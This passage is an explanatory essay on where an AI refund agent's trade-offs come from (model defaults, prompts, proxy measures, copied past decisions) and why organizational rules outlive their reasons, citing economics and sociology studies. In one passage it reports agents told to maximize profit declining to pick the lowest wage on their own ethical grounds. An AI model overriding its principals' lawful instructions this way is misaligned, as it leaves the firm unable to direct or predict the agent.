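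This discretion is also more uniform. Ten clerks will differ on what looks suspicious. That is unfair to customers who get a strict clerk, but a manager who sees them disagree may realize that the rule is unclear. If a single model handles every claim, its quirks affect all the customers, and there may be no disagreement for a manager to see. Adding a second agent as a reviewer may not help because, as Liu warns, the reviewer may make the same error.

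A clerk who refuses ten people in a month over a change of address may start to feel uneasy. An agent that starts each session fresh can't notice the pattern unless it has notes on the earlier cases. In principle the shop could spot such patterns more easily than it did with clerks, since the agent's logs can record every exception and refusal, while the exceptions a clerk makes out of kindness may go unrecorded. But someone has to decide to read the logs, and a manager who believes the agent is simply following the policy has little reason to.

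One remedy is to have the agent consult people more often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints. How well such checkpoints preserve human repair depends on which cases reach a person.

Ruissalo (2024), in *Transition to Human-AI Work*, studied one such arrangement at a large Finnish accounting company through 66 interviews in 2020 and 2021. The company introduced a machine-learning system, a simpler technology than today's agents, to predict how to enter invoices in its clients' accounts. The developers asked the accountants how they did their work, but the accountants did not help choose which tasks the system would take over. They could switch the system off for a particular client or supplier. The system was also designed to list any prediction below a set confidence level so that an accountant could check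 and correct it.

A check like this catches cases in which the system has low confidence in its answer, but human reviewers may still miss some of the errors. In the research that Bovens and Zouridis cite, most mistakes occurred when officials relied too heavily on an expert system that gave them incomplete support. The check also misses bad trade-offs that can produce high-confidence answers. If the shop's agent has high confidence that a claim scores above 0.2, it will refuse the claim without asking anyone, even if 0.2 is no longer a sensible threshold.

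## Where an agent's trade-offs come from

Someone at the shop could find the 0.2 cutoff and question it. An agent told to "refuse claims that look suspicious" has no such number, but it still applies some threshold. That threshold may come from the underlying model, other parts of the instructions, the measure that the vendor or the shop is trying to improve, or earlier decisions that the agent copies.

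### What a model does when nobody says what matters

Economists have begun to measure a model's own contribution to an agent's trade-offs by giving it choices and telling it as little as possible about the goal. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski had a language model manage an invented firm and make 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or spending that benefits society. Each decision had two to five options, and the prompt gave the dollar value of every option to shareholders, employees, consumers and society at large.

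They then looked for the weights that best explained the choices, much as policy capturing does for people's decisions. Their formula for the value of an option is

U = (θ₁S^ρ + θ₂E^ρ + θ₃C^ρ + θ₄P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where S, E, C and P are the gains of shareholders, employees, consumers and the wider public. The weights θ add up to 1. The exponent ρ describes how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, the formula ranks options by a plain weighted sum. When ρ is below 1, an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to a group that has little. The fitting procedure allows for some randomness in the choices and finds the values that make the observed choices most likely.

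When the prompt didn't describe the firm, employees got the highest weight, 0.381, followed by shareholders at 0.339, society at 0.151 and consumers at 0.128. The value of ρ was about 0.79. So if employees and consumers started with the same amount, an extra dollar for employees counted about as much as three extra dollars for consumers. If employees started with twice as much as consumers, an extra dollar for employees counted about as much as $2.60 for consumers.

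In one published scenario, a wage of $7.07 would give shareholders $2,029 and employees $446. Raising the wage to $8.19 would move $543 from shareholders to employees without affecting anyone else. With the fitted weights, the formula ranks the higher wage first. A firm that cared only about profit would lose $543 on that decision because of a default it had never set.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, so we can infer little about newer models from the exact weights. The prompts were also not entirely neutral. Foster and Rawski had a larger model write them, with instructions to give no guidance on how to judge the options, but one of the published prompts says the firm's goal is "to balance the interests of different stakeholders". Some of the weight on employees may therefore come from the prompts. Shareholders also make a loss in some of the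 options, and the formula can't be applied directly to losses because a negative number raised to a power such as 0.79 is not a real number. The weights therefore depend on how the fitting handled those losses.

### Fairness, equal pay and risk in other models

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied ten freely downloadable models, most of them newer than Llama-3.1-8B, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. In their main test, the dictator game, a model divides a sum of money with another player. The other player cannot punish a low offer, because the model keeps the whole sum if the offer is rejected. A player interested only in money would offer nothing. Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often did, but most of the models leaned toward an even split.

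Cook and colleagues describe these choices with a penalty for inequality. If p is the share offered, the value of any offer up to one half is

v = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p).

Offering one more cent costs the player a cent and narrows the gap between the players by two, so an even split is best whenever α is above one half. Cook and colleagues cite estimates for people that are just under one half. Their own estimates for the models ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7, except for Maverick, at about 0.2, and Gemma 3, whose offers varied too little to allow an estimate.

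The models may have made these offers because they recognized the game, rather than because they have a strong taste for fairness. Microsoft's Phi 4 explained its offer of 40 percent by citing research in which people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but in this game the other player's acceptance doesn't affect how much money the model gets. Phi 4 may have been recalling a textbook result from a similar game. If so, its offers would be a poor guide to how it treats customers.

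Other tests come closer to a firm's daily decisions. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) proposes "litmus tests", which measure a model's tendencies in trade-offs that have no right answer. In one, a model has to balance a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. A 2026 version covers 16 models.

Attitudes to risk vary too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed only in their expected return, μ, and the standard deviation of that return, σ. The twelve included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Buchanan and Foster scored each investment as

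V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

Differences within this range could change a firm's choice between an investment that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier one adds 5 percentage points of return but raises the term in brackets from 125 to 1,000, so it is the better choice if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. Given the same prompt, Qwen would probably choose the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

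Foster also runs a public leaderboard for newer models. According to Ivey Business School, where he works, it compares how rationally they handle economic trade-offs. The comparison is useful, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still give customers less weight than the firm would.

### How safety training can change attitudes to risk

Developers shape some of these defaults unintentionally. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times per model. In one task, a model had 10 dollars and could bet any part of it, with a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67 percent chance of losing the bet. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. Some models consistently bet everything, while others bet little or nothing.

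Models with better safety ratings tended to take fewer risks. To test whether one caused the other, Ouyang and colleagues further trained five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. The full set had only 178 examples. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent, and the models remained more cautious even when prompted to take more risks.

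The training also affected a more practical task, forecasting companies' investment spending from transcripts of their earnings calls. Light or moderate training sometimes made the models' forecasts more accurate, but heavier training made them too low.

A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has chosen harmlessness, but may never have considered how cautious the model should be with money. The effect of this training on financial caution could be much larger or smaller in current commercial models, because their developers use far more varied training than 178 examples. It's also unclear whether extra caution would make the shop's agent more likely to pay a doubtful claim or to refuse it, since both are risky.

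Ouyang and colleagues also found that models from the same family can differ strongly, and they warn about silent updates. If the vendor replaces the model behind the shop's agent, the shop's trade-off could change without anyone at the shop doing anything.

### Whether the choices survive rewording

It would make little sense to call a model's trade-off weights defaults if they shifted with every change of phrasing. Changing the amount of money at stake seems to have a limited effect on them. In the dictator game, the size of the sum made almost no difference to offers. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes of their most realistic investment task by 10 and by 100, the models' original ranking explained 73 and 95 percent of the variation in the new rankings, respectively. In two other tasks the share was lower, between 45 and 64 percent.

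Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models preferred an investment that was better on both return and risk, and that the models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But most of them did not treat two identical options equally, and adding a third option that was clearly worse often changed how strongly they favored one of the original two. Such changes seldom reverse a choice unless the options are close, as they are in refund cases near the cutoff. Listing "refuse" before "pay" in the instructions might change the decision in some of those cases.

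(Buchanan and Foster canceled out much of the effect of order by presenting each pair both ways round. An agent at work normally sees a case once, in one order.)

A model's role can matter more than the order of the options. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised the player with the money, it recommended offering about 1 percent. When it played that part in a prompt that described the game from outside, it offered about 44 percent. An adviser arguably should favor its client, so these answers don't necessarily conflict. But when the prompt addressed the model directly as a participant, it offered only about 16 percent, though its position in the game was the same. AllenAI's OLMo 2 offered roughly half in every version.

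This is a problem for a common way of introducing agents. The shop might have its agent advise a clerk for a month, then let the agent decide alone if the advice looks good. For some models, a month of good advice may be weak evidence of how the agent will decide on its own.

The checks so far are patchy. In EconEvals, Fish and colleagues tried 36 different user names, but only on a test of patience, so that check doesn't show whether models would still balance revenue and equal pay the same way if the prompt were reworded. Buchanan and Foster made the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas an agent usually works through several steps. More steps may not make choices more stable, since Cook and colleagues found that models chose less consistently in a simulated job search, which required a series of decisions.

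### What the firm's instructions change

Instead of accepting a model's defaults, a firm can state its goals in the agent's prompt. In their second experiment, Foster and Rawski gave the same model the same 1,000 decisions and assigned each one to a for-profit firm, a nonprofit or a firm that serves all four groups. The prompt described the firm's industry and its strategic aim.

In the for-profit firm, the weight on shareholders rose from 0.339 to 0.573. The whole increase came from the weights on consumers and society, which fell to 0.001 and 0.012 respectively. Foster and Rawski write that the weight on employees decreased, but their estimates show a small rise from 0.381 to 0.414, which could be chance.

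The resistance is more striking because the prompt was so forceful. The published example for a for-profit firm ends with an instruction to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return is the best one. Even so, employees still received about two fifths of the total weight. Since that instruction goes well beyond describing the firm, the experiment probably overstates the effect of a mild description.

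Foster describes a similar pattern in the Ivey article. He told agents to maximize shareholder profit and let them choose among several wages, any of which employees would accept. The agents did not choose the lowest wage. Their stated reason, in his paraphrase, was that paying it would be "unethical". A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice, but the choice went against the instruction.

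The other two descriptions had less effect. For the firm that serves everyone, employees still had almost four times the weight of consumers. For the nonprofit, shareholders kept a weight of 0.301, although nonprofits don't have shareholders.

An instruction seems to adjust a default without replacing it, at least in this small model, and the adjustment may affect a group the instruction's writer did not have in mind. A manager at the shop who adds "protect our margins" may be thinking of waste in the warehouse. If the agent behaved like this model, much of the change would fall on honest customers.

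### Training the model on a chosen trade-off

Foster and Rawski also tried fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's internal settings. They wrote down target weights for three kinds of firm and used the formula to find the best option in 10,000 scenarios. For each scenario they produced one answer arguing for the best option and another arguing for a randomly chosen alternative. Training made the models more likely to argue for the best option. They then tested the models on decisions that were not in the training data.

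| | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the firm | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Described as for-profit | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Described as serving everyone | 0.340 | 0.422 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| Described as nonprofit | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| Trained for profit (target) | 0.730 (1.00) | 0.268 (0) | 0.001 (0) | 0.001 (0) |
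| Trained to serve everyone (target) | 0.226 (0.25) | 0.287 (0.25) | 0.310 (0.25) | 0.177 (0.25) |
| Trained as nonprofit (target) | 0.138 (0) | 0.240 (0.40) | 0.352 (0.40) | 0.270 (0.20) |

Training brought the models' trade-offs much closer to the targets than description did, especially for the firm that serves everyone. But the model trained purely for profit still gave employees more than a quarter of the weight.

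Buchanan and Foster came closer to their targets with the same base model on the simpler trade-off between return and risk. They trained directly on how strongly the model should favor one investment over another. For a target β of 0.0045 they measured 0.00456, and for a target of 0.0001 they measured 0.000087. Their reported standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals too narrow to include either target, although they write that both targets lie within the intervals. A precise target for one narrow type of decision is probably easier to reach than a balance among four groups across three types of decision.

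Training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. Foster and Rawski asked their models whether to divert a runaway trolley from a box holding $10,000 of shareholder profit onto a track where two employees were tied. The model trained for profit saved the money in all 20 trials, and the other models never did. The test used a setting that makes a model repeat itself almost exactly, so the 20 trials are closer to one answer than to 20 independent ones. The result is still alarming, because the model's training covered only wages, prices and public benefits. In the Ivey article, Foster advises firms to keep a copy of the original model for comparison.

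Side effects can also be good. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe an earlier trial in which retraining a leading model on a formal account of preferences changed its measured preferences and improved its safety behavior in other areas. They propose testing models this way before use and encouraging the practice through disclosure, certification and insurance.

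### The measure that stands in for the goal

Many systems have no explicit weights for different groups. Their designers choose a measure to predict or improve, and anything the measure leaves out gets no weight. Suppose the vendor of the shop's agent compares versions by how many refund dollars they save. Refusing an honest customer who then gives up counts as a saving, just as stopping a fraudster does. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes D, the cost of refusing an honest customer, zero or less. The best cutoff is then zero, so the agent scores best by refusing any claim with the slightest chance of fraud. If the vendor counted only complaints, the cost of fraud would be zero instead, and the agent would score best by paying everyone.

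Developers commonly substitute something they can measure for what they want to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data-science team. One of the team's projects was for a business that sold car dealers the details of potential buyers with poor credit. The business's managers wanted better leads. A good lead might have been a person whom a dealer would agree to finance, but the available data on dealers' decisions were not good enough to predict that, so the team used credit scores instead.

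Using credit scores was a reasonable way to deal with a shortage of data, but it also affected which people dealers would hear about, which the team had not set out to decide. Passi and Barocas concluded that such problem definitions are open to negotiation and "rarely worked out with explicit normative considerations in mind". They studied only one team, but their account fits Cyert and March's description of firms in general, where people settle for an answer that works for their own part of the problem.

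*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harm a substitute can do in American health care. The study examined a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted what each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. The program did not use race as an input.

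The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system had been spending about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, often because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

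The researchers then worked with the program's developer on a different target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent. The designers could have chosen such a target at the start, since the data were available. Cost was an understandable choice, because sick people do tend to need expensive care and a hospital might legitimately want to know who will be expensive. The problem came from using the cost predictions to decide who needed help.

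That program was a conventional prediction model with no language model in it, but an agent that bases refunds on a fraud score likewise depends on somebody's definition of fraud.

### Past decisions that the agent copies

The shop's own records would be a natural place to find such a definition. A vendor could train the fraud score on old claims, or the agent could look up similar cases in its memory and follow them. Foster and Rawski's training suggests that a model can learn a trade-off from examples of decisions. They calculated the right answers from a formula, but a firm without one could use its clerks' answers, and the model would then probably move toward whatever trade-off those answers contained.

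Learning from past records has advantages. An agent might keep the leniency of the earlier clerk who made exceptions for people who had moved, if the records show her decisions and enough about each case.

But records of decisions can misrepresent the facts. Suppose that 1,000 past claims came from customers with a new address, that 100 of them were fraudulent, and that the clerks refused 300. Nobody investigated the refusals, so the vendor counts each one as a fraud. If the program can't tell these claims apart, it gives each a score of about 0.3, although the true probability of fraud is 0.1. With the cutoff at 0.2, the agent will refuse every future claim of this kind. The clerks paid 70 percent of such claims, and with an accurate score the agent would have paid them all.

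The copy in this example is much harsher than the original, because the cutoff turns an occasional refusal into a rule. The error is also hard for the shop to correct, because it may later discover fraud in a claim the agent paid, but a customer who is refused usually goes away without the shop learning whether she was honest. If the vendor later retrains the score on the agent's refusals, those refusals will look like evidence that people with new addresses are fraudsters.

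### Who could have chosen, and what they leave behind

These sources differ in how easily the shop could trace a trade-off to somebody's decision.

| Source | Who could have chosen the trade-off | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| The model's defaults | The developer, although the trade-off may be a side effect of training for something else | No text at the firm, only the model's choices and a log of which version made them |
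| Instructions | Whoever at the firm or the vendor wrote or approved them | The wording and perhaps its edit history, but not the weights that result from it |
| The measure | The managers and data specialists who settled on it | The name of the target in the code or the contract, often without the alternatives they rejected |
| Past decisions | Many clerks, one case at a time, and whoever selected the records | The records themselves, usually without the reasons and without the truth about refused claims |

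Instructions are the easiest source of an agent's trade-offs to inspect, so a firm may overestimate their importance. An auditor can read the instruction "protect our margins", but neither the auditor nor the manager who wrote it can tell from the wording how much weight the model's defaults still have. Target weights like those Foster and Rawski used for training would leave a clearer record, but few firms could supply them. In the Ivey article, Foster says that most firms have not worked out what their values are, let alone written them down precisely enough for a model.

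A refusal looks the same to the customer whatever its cause, and one cause can mask another. A lenient model may offset a harsh fraud score for years. If the vendor then installs a less lenient model, refusals rise, and the shop may blame the new model for a trade-off that was in the score all along. To find the cause, the shop could rerun the same old claims through the agent, changing only the model, the instructions or the score each time. This would show which part changes the outcome, but not who chose that part or why.

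## Why procedures outlast their reasons in human organizations

Suppose the shop does trace its 0.2 cutoff to a founder who feared insolvency. It would still be odd that clerks kept applying it after that fear had passed, since any of them could have asked what it was for. Part of the explanation is that firms need their routines to survive staff turnover. Levitt and March (1988), in a review of how organizations learn, treated routines as a store of past lessons that remains after the people who learned them have left. But a routine can preserve a lesson without the reason for it, and a newcomer then can't easily tell whether the reason still holds.

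### Norms that outlive the people who started them

Psychologists have watched this happen in the laboratory by planting a bad answer in a group and then replacing its members one at a time. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. People who had heard no one else's estimate said it moved about 4 inches. In the experimental groups, the researchers' confederates announced estimates of around 15 inches, and the real participants mostly went along. After each round a newcomer replaced one member, until no confederates remained.

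Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that significant traces of the exaggeration lasted for about four or five rounds after the last confederate had gone. By then, nobody in a group of three had ever heard a confederate. The participants were passing on an error they had learned from people who had learned it in good faith.

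The error faded, and estimates returned to the level of groups that had never included a confederate. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition, because each newcomer shifts it slightly back toward what people would naturally say. That may be too optimistic for firms. Newcomers in the dark room could see the light and judge it for themselves, but a new clerk who inherits a fraud cutoff has no comparable impression of what it should be, and so has less basis for correcting it.

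How long a tradition lasts also depends on how easy it is to follow. In *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) used a game in which group members each chose a number without conferring, and the numbers had to add up to a target. They taught the founding members either a simple strategy or a complicated one. Later generations faithfully passed on the simple strategy but soon dropped the complicated one. By this standard, a rule such as "refuse above 0.2" would tend to last, since anyone can apply it in a second.

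Newcomers can also correct a tradition if its drawbacks are plain enough. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four students solve anagrams for money and replaced one student every 12 minutes, for 10 to 15 generations. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents but made the group wait one, two or three minutes before the next anagram. Solving an anagram took about a minute, so each member earned about 10 cents a minute from red and 25 cents every two, three or four minutes from blue.

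| Wait after a blue anagram | Red, cents per minute | Blue, cents per minute | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 12.5 | Weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 8.3 | General preference for red, with large later shifts to blue in two groups |
| 3 minutes | 10 | 6.3 | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

Only the three-minute wait, where the wrong choice cost more than a third of the group's earnings, produced the same tradition everywhere. Observers also recorded what the students told each other and each newcomer. Some of it was accurate, some was "mythology" (a false account of how the game worked), and some was just an order to choose one color. So a newcomer could learn the right choice with a wrong reason or no reason, which does no harm until the payoffs change.

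Lynne Zucker reran the moving-light experiment in 1977, varying how she described the situation to participants. She told some only that they would be working with another person. She told others that they were part of an organization, and in a further version she gave the longest-serving member the title "Light Operator". The more official the setting, the more faithfully newcomers passed on the inflated estimate, and the more they resisted someone who later contradicted it.

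The light had not changed, but an estimate that comes with a job title is harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. In a later review, Zucker (1987) described institutions as patterns of action that have the quality of a rule or a fact and belong to formal structures rather than particular people. Staff at the shop are less likely to argue with "company policy" than with a colleague who says that one honest customer is worth a quarter of a fraud. Zucker's participants had nothing at stake, though, so her experiment doesn't show how long such deference would last if it cost them money.

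### Routines that nobody knows as a whole

One person can remember an estimate and pass it on, but most routines need several people, each of whom may know only part of the sequence. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied how such sequences form by having pairs of people play a card game repeatedly. Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and 40 deals, and published the rules and some of the moves.

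The game has six cards, the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Two players hold one each, one card lies face up, one lies on a square called the target, and two lie face down. The players try to get the red two onto the target. At each turn a player swaps cards or passes. Colorkeeper may swap with the target only if the two cards match in color, and Numberkeeper only if they match in number. Neither can see the other's card, and faster pairs earn more.

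In one of Egidi's deals, Colorkeeper held the red two, Numberkeeper held the black four, the black two lay face up and the black three was on the target. The pair could finish in four moves:

1. Colorkeeper swaps the red two for the black two.
2. Numberkeeper swaps the black four for the red two, now lying face up.
3. Colorkeeper puts the black two on the target in place of the black three.
4. Numberkeeper puts the red two on the target in place of the black two.

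Five of the 32 pairs did this. Another six began the same way, but Numberkeeper then swapped with a face-down card even though the red two was visible, and these pairs needed six moves. In six other pairs, Numberkeeper first turned the target red and Colorkeeper finished, which took five moves. The longest recorded attempt took 20 moves. Hidden cards explain some of these detours, since a move that looks wasteful afterward may have been a sensible guess.

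Habit accounts for others. Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs developed interlocking patterns of moves that had the main features of organizational routines, including speed, reliability and a tendency to carry over into situations where they worked badly. They argue that players store their parts in procedural memory, the kind that holds skills such as riding a bicycle and that people find hard to put into words. In a later version of the game, players first practiced on deals that suited one of two strategies. When everyone moved on to the same mixed deals, they kept favoring the strategy they had practiced, and some used it every time, even on deals where the other was clearly quicker. (Researchers call the equivalent in a firm, where skill at an inferior method discourages people from trying a better one, a competency trap.)

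Egidi doubts that players memorize whole sequences, because there are too many possible deals. He thinks each player learns a few rules like "if this card is showing, do that", and that the joint routine comes from the two players' rules interacting. If he's right, neither player could explain the full routine, and a player who found a better method could not adopt it alone. A clerk who wants to treat doubtful refund claims differently faces a similar problem if the warehouse and the finance department have built their own habits around the old treatment.

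### What happens to written rules

Written rules should be easier to correct, because people can look them up and amend them. They also leave dated records, which let researchers follow thousands of decisions to add, revise or abolish a rule. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) does this for Stanford University, covering matters from purchasing and accounting to tenure and the student honor system. *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), a Finnish review of the book, gives the period as 1891 to 1987 and summarizes the results.

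New administrative rules tended to follow problems, such as cuts in public funding, new government regulation or a rise in student numbers. Academic rules were less affected by such pressures. Rules on related subjects tended to change at around the same time, probably because officials who were looking at one noticed the others. The university also went through long periods in which the people in charge thought the rules of their own era were sensible and made fewer changes. Revision therefore depended on what officials were paying attention to, as well as on which rules had gone wrong.

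Stanford created more rules than it abolished, as people who write instructions for AI agents also tend to do. Schulz (1998), in *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, found that the university's rule production slowed as the number of rules rose, contrary to the idea that bureaucracy keeps generating more bureaucracy. He argues that an organization with more rules handles more of its problems by routine, so it meets fewer situations that seem new and has less reason to write more rules.

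This is less reassuring about old rules than about red tape. If staff process a case under an existing rule, they may never treat it as a new problem, even when it is one. The number of rules doesn't always grow, either. *Weber and legal rule evolution* examined a regional water law over 90 years and found that the number of sections repeatedly grew gradually and then collapsed rapidly, ending up lower than before.

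Researchers disagree about whether a rule becomes more or less likely to change as it ages. Some argue that people get used to a rule, which makes it steadily less likely to change. Others argue that the world changes around it, which makes it steadily more likely to need changing. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) starts from then-recent evidence that both happen, depending on the kind of change. In some settings, the longer a rule has gone unchanged, the less likely people are to revise it and the more likely they are to abolish it.

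Schulz used a simulation to show that tolerating obsolete rules could produce this pattern, because such rules can "grow obsolete beyond repair". Imagine that the shop once required customers to mail in a printed photograph of the damage. When most people had switched to digital photographs, a small revision would have fixed the rule, but staff found it easier to overlook the problem. Some years later the rule also named a closed office and a discontinued form. By then nobody would bother to revise it, and the only sensible change was to delete it.

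The personnel rules of a German bank provide the best test of these ideas. The bank introduced its rulebook at the end of 1970. Almost any employee could propose a change, the administrator for that area decided after consulting managers, and the bank sent replacement pages to its departments every week. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, counted 655 changes to 246 rules by the end of 1988. Although the procedure was fairly open, 103 of the rules never changed during that period.

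*Standard operating procedures and organizational learning* (Beck and Kieser, 1997), an early study of the bank, found that older rules were less likely to be abolished, which Beck and Kieser attributed to habit. Schulz's apparently contrary finding concerns the time since a rule's last change, not the age of the rule itself. Beck and Kieser also found that a version of a rule became more likely to disappear the longer it had stood, but changes inside and outside the bank explained this effect. Such changes led the bank to abolish rules but had hardly any influence on whether it revised them. So the passage of time alone may not be enough to end a rule. Something has to happen that makes people look at it, and they may then remove it altogether. *Unspectacular Organizational Change in Normal Times*, also about the bank, likewise found that as revisions to a rule became rarer, the need to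 abolish it grew.

Researchers disagree more sharply over whether changing a rule makes further changes more likely. The Stanford study found that it does, as did many earlier studies of organizations. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode think this could be a statistical illusion. To illustrate their argument with made-up numbers, suppose 100 calm rules each have a 10 percent chance of changing in any year, and 100 volatile rules each have a 50 percent chance. If 10 calm rules and 50 volatile ones change in the first year, the expected rate of change the next year is 43 percent among those 60 rules and 24 percent among the other 140. Past change predicts future change even though each rule's own chance of changing has stayed the same.

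To avoid this, Beck, Bruederl and Woywode (2008) compared each rule only with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. With the usual method, bank rules that had changed more often were more likely to change again. With fixed effects, they were less likely to, and the relationship also reversed for the quality rules of an international manufacturer and for two kinds of change at Viennese newspapers. *Momentum or deceleration?* therefore concludes that change slows down as changes accumulate. Differences in how prone rules are to change could also account for part of the decline in revisions that Schulz set out to explain, because rules that have gone a long time without revision are mostly the less change-prone ones.

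Fixed effects can bias estimates in the opposite direction. A rule that changed three times in the whole record necessarily has no changes left after the third, so past changes appear to prevent new ones. The true effect may well be negative, but the size of the estimates is hard to trust.

Beck, Brüderl and Woywode estimated separate effects for a rule's age and for the years since its last change. Both increase together when a rule is neglected, so we have to add the effects. For the bank, the sum is 0.070 − 0.080 = −0.010, so another year of neglect lowers the odds of a change in a given month by about 1 percent, or practically nothing. For the manufacturer, it is 0.369 + 0.051 = 0.420, which raises the odds by about half. Beck (2002), in *Kumulation und Verweildauerabhängigkeit von Regeländerungen*, also found that the manufacturer's rules became more likely to change as the current version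 aged. The two companies differ too much for us to safely assume that a firm's rules will get attention merely because they are old.

Experience with rules also seems to make them more stable. Beck and Kieser (2003), in *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning*, found this at the bank, and were surprised that a larger rulebook did not slow change. Longer individual rules changed more often. These researchers all tend to read stability as a sign that people have refined a rule until it fits. It could equally mean that people have stopped reviewing the rule, and we can't tell which from a record of changes. In November 1989 the bank overhauled the whole rulebook to make it shorter and more manageable, merging some rules and abolishing others. The procedure for changing single rules had handled hundreds of changes, but it had evidently left many rules that still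 needed attention.

### Why selection can favor firms that resist change

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argues that competition tends to favor organizations that are slow to change, even when their routines are outdated. Customers, investors and courts prefer organizations that deliver about the same quality each time and can account for what they did. To do that, an organization has to reproduce the same roles, rules and routines from one day to the next, and whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. Since unreliable organizations fail more often, the survivors tend to be inert.

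Hannan and Freeman called an organization inert if it changes more slowly than its surroundings, so an inert organization can still change. They distinguished an organization's periphery from its core, which includes its mission, lines of authority and basic technology. Changing the core is dangerous because it temporarily makes an old organization as fragile as a new one. And in a very uncertain world, they thought, attempts to adapt are "essentially random with respect to future value", so organizations often take this risk without benefiting.

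Tests of this theory have given conflicting results. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode suspected that the usual methods were misleading here as well, because successful firms make some kinds of change and struggling firms make others. They followed employment at about 1,400 young businesses in and around Munich. With the usual method, businesses that moved, enlarged their premises, raised more capital or changed their legal form appeared to grow faster afterward. When the researchers compared each business with itself over time, those changes made no significant difference, but replacing the chief executive reduced annual growth by about 10 percentage points. That fits Hannan and Freeman's distinction between core and periphery. However, nearly all the businesses had fewer than ten employees, and replacing the boss disrupts a five-person firm more than a large one.

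If Hannan and Freeman are right, a firm's survival is poor evidence that any particular routine in it works well, because competition acts on the whole firm. The kitchenware shop could thrive because it sells good pans and delivers them on time, even while it refuses far too many honest customers. Its reliability might even help preserve the cutoff, since a manager who values consistent treatment has a reason not to change it.

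In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert showed that a firm can overcome resource rigidity, a failure to change what it invests in, while worsening routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. He studied American newspapers as the internet began to threaten print. Once managers saw the danger, they found money for websites. But the sense of threat also led them to tighten control, experiment less and fall back on what they knew, so they often ran the new site like the printed paper. Newspapers adapted their routines better when they brought in outsiders and separated the online business from the print one.

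Gilbert's distinction suggests that new spending isn't necessarily a sign of new thinking. A shop that replaces its clerks with an AI agent has greatly changed its resources, but it may copy the old refund rule into the new system without reconsidering it.

### The race coefficient in the kidney formula

A number inside a technical system can last especially long because the people who use the system's results never see it. For about two decades, American laboratories used formulas that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result.

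Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published a formula based on 1,628 patients with kidney disease, about one in eight of them Black. At the same measured kidney function, Black patients had higher creatinine on average, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The formula corrected for this by multiplying a Black patient's result by a fixed number, which was 1.212 in the version most laboratories adopted and 1.159 in a 2009 successor.

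A federal education program and professional bodies encouraged laboratories to report the estimate automatically with every creatinine test. Laboratory software did the multiplication, and many reports printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. A doctor could use the formula for years without knowing how large the correction was or what evidence supported it.

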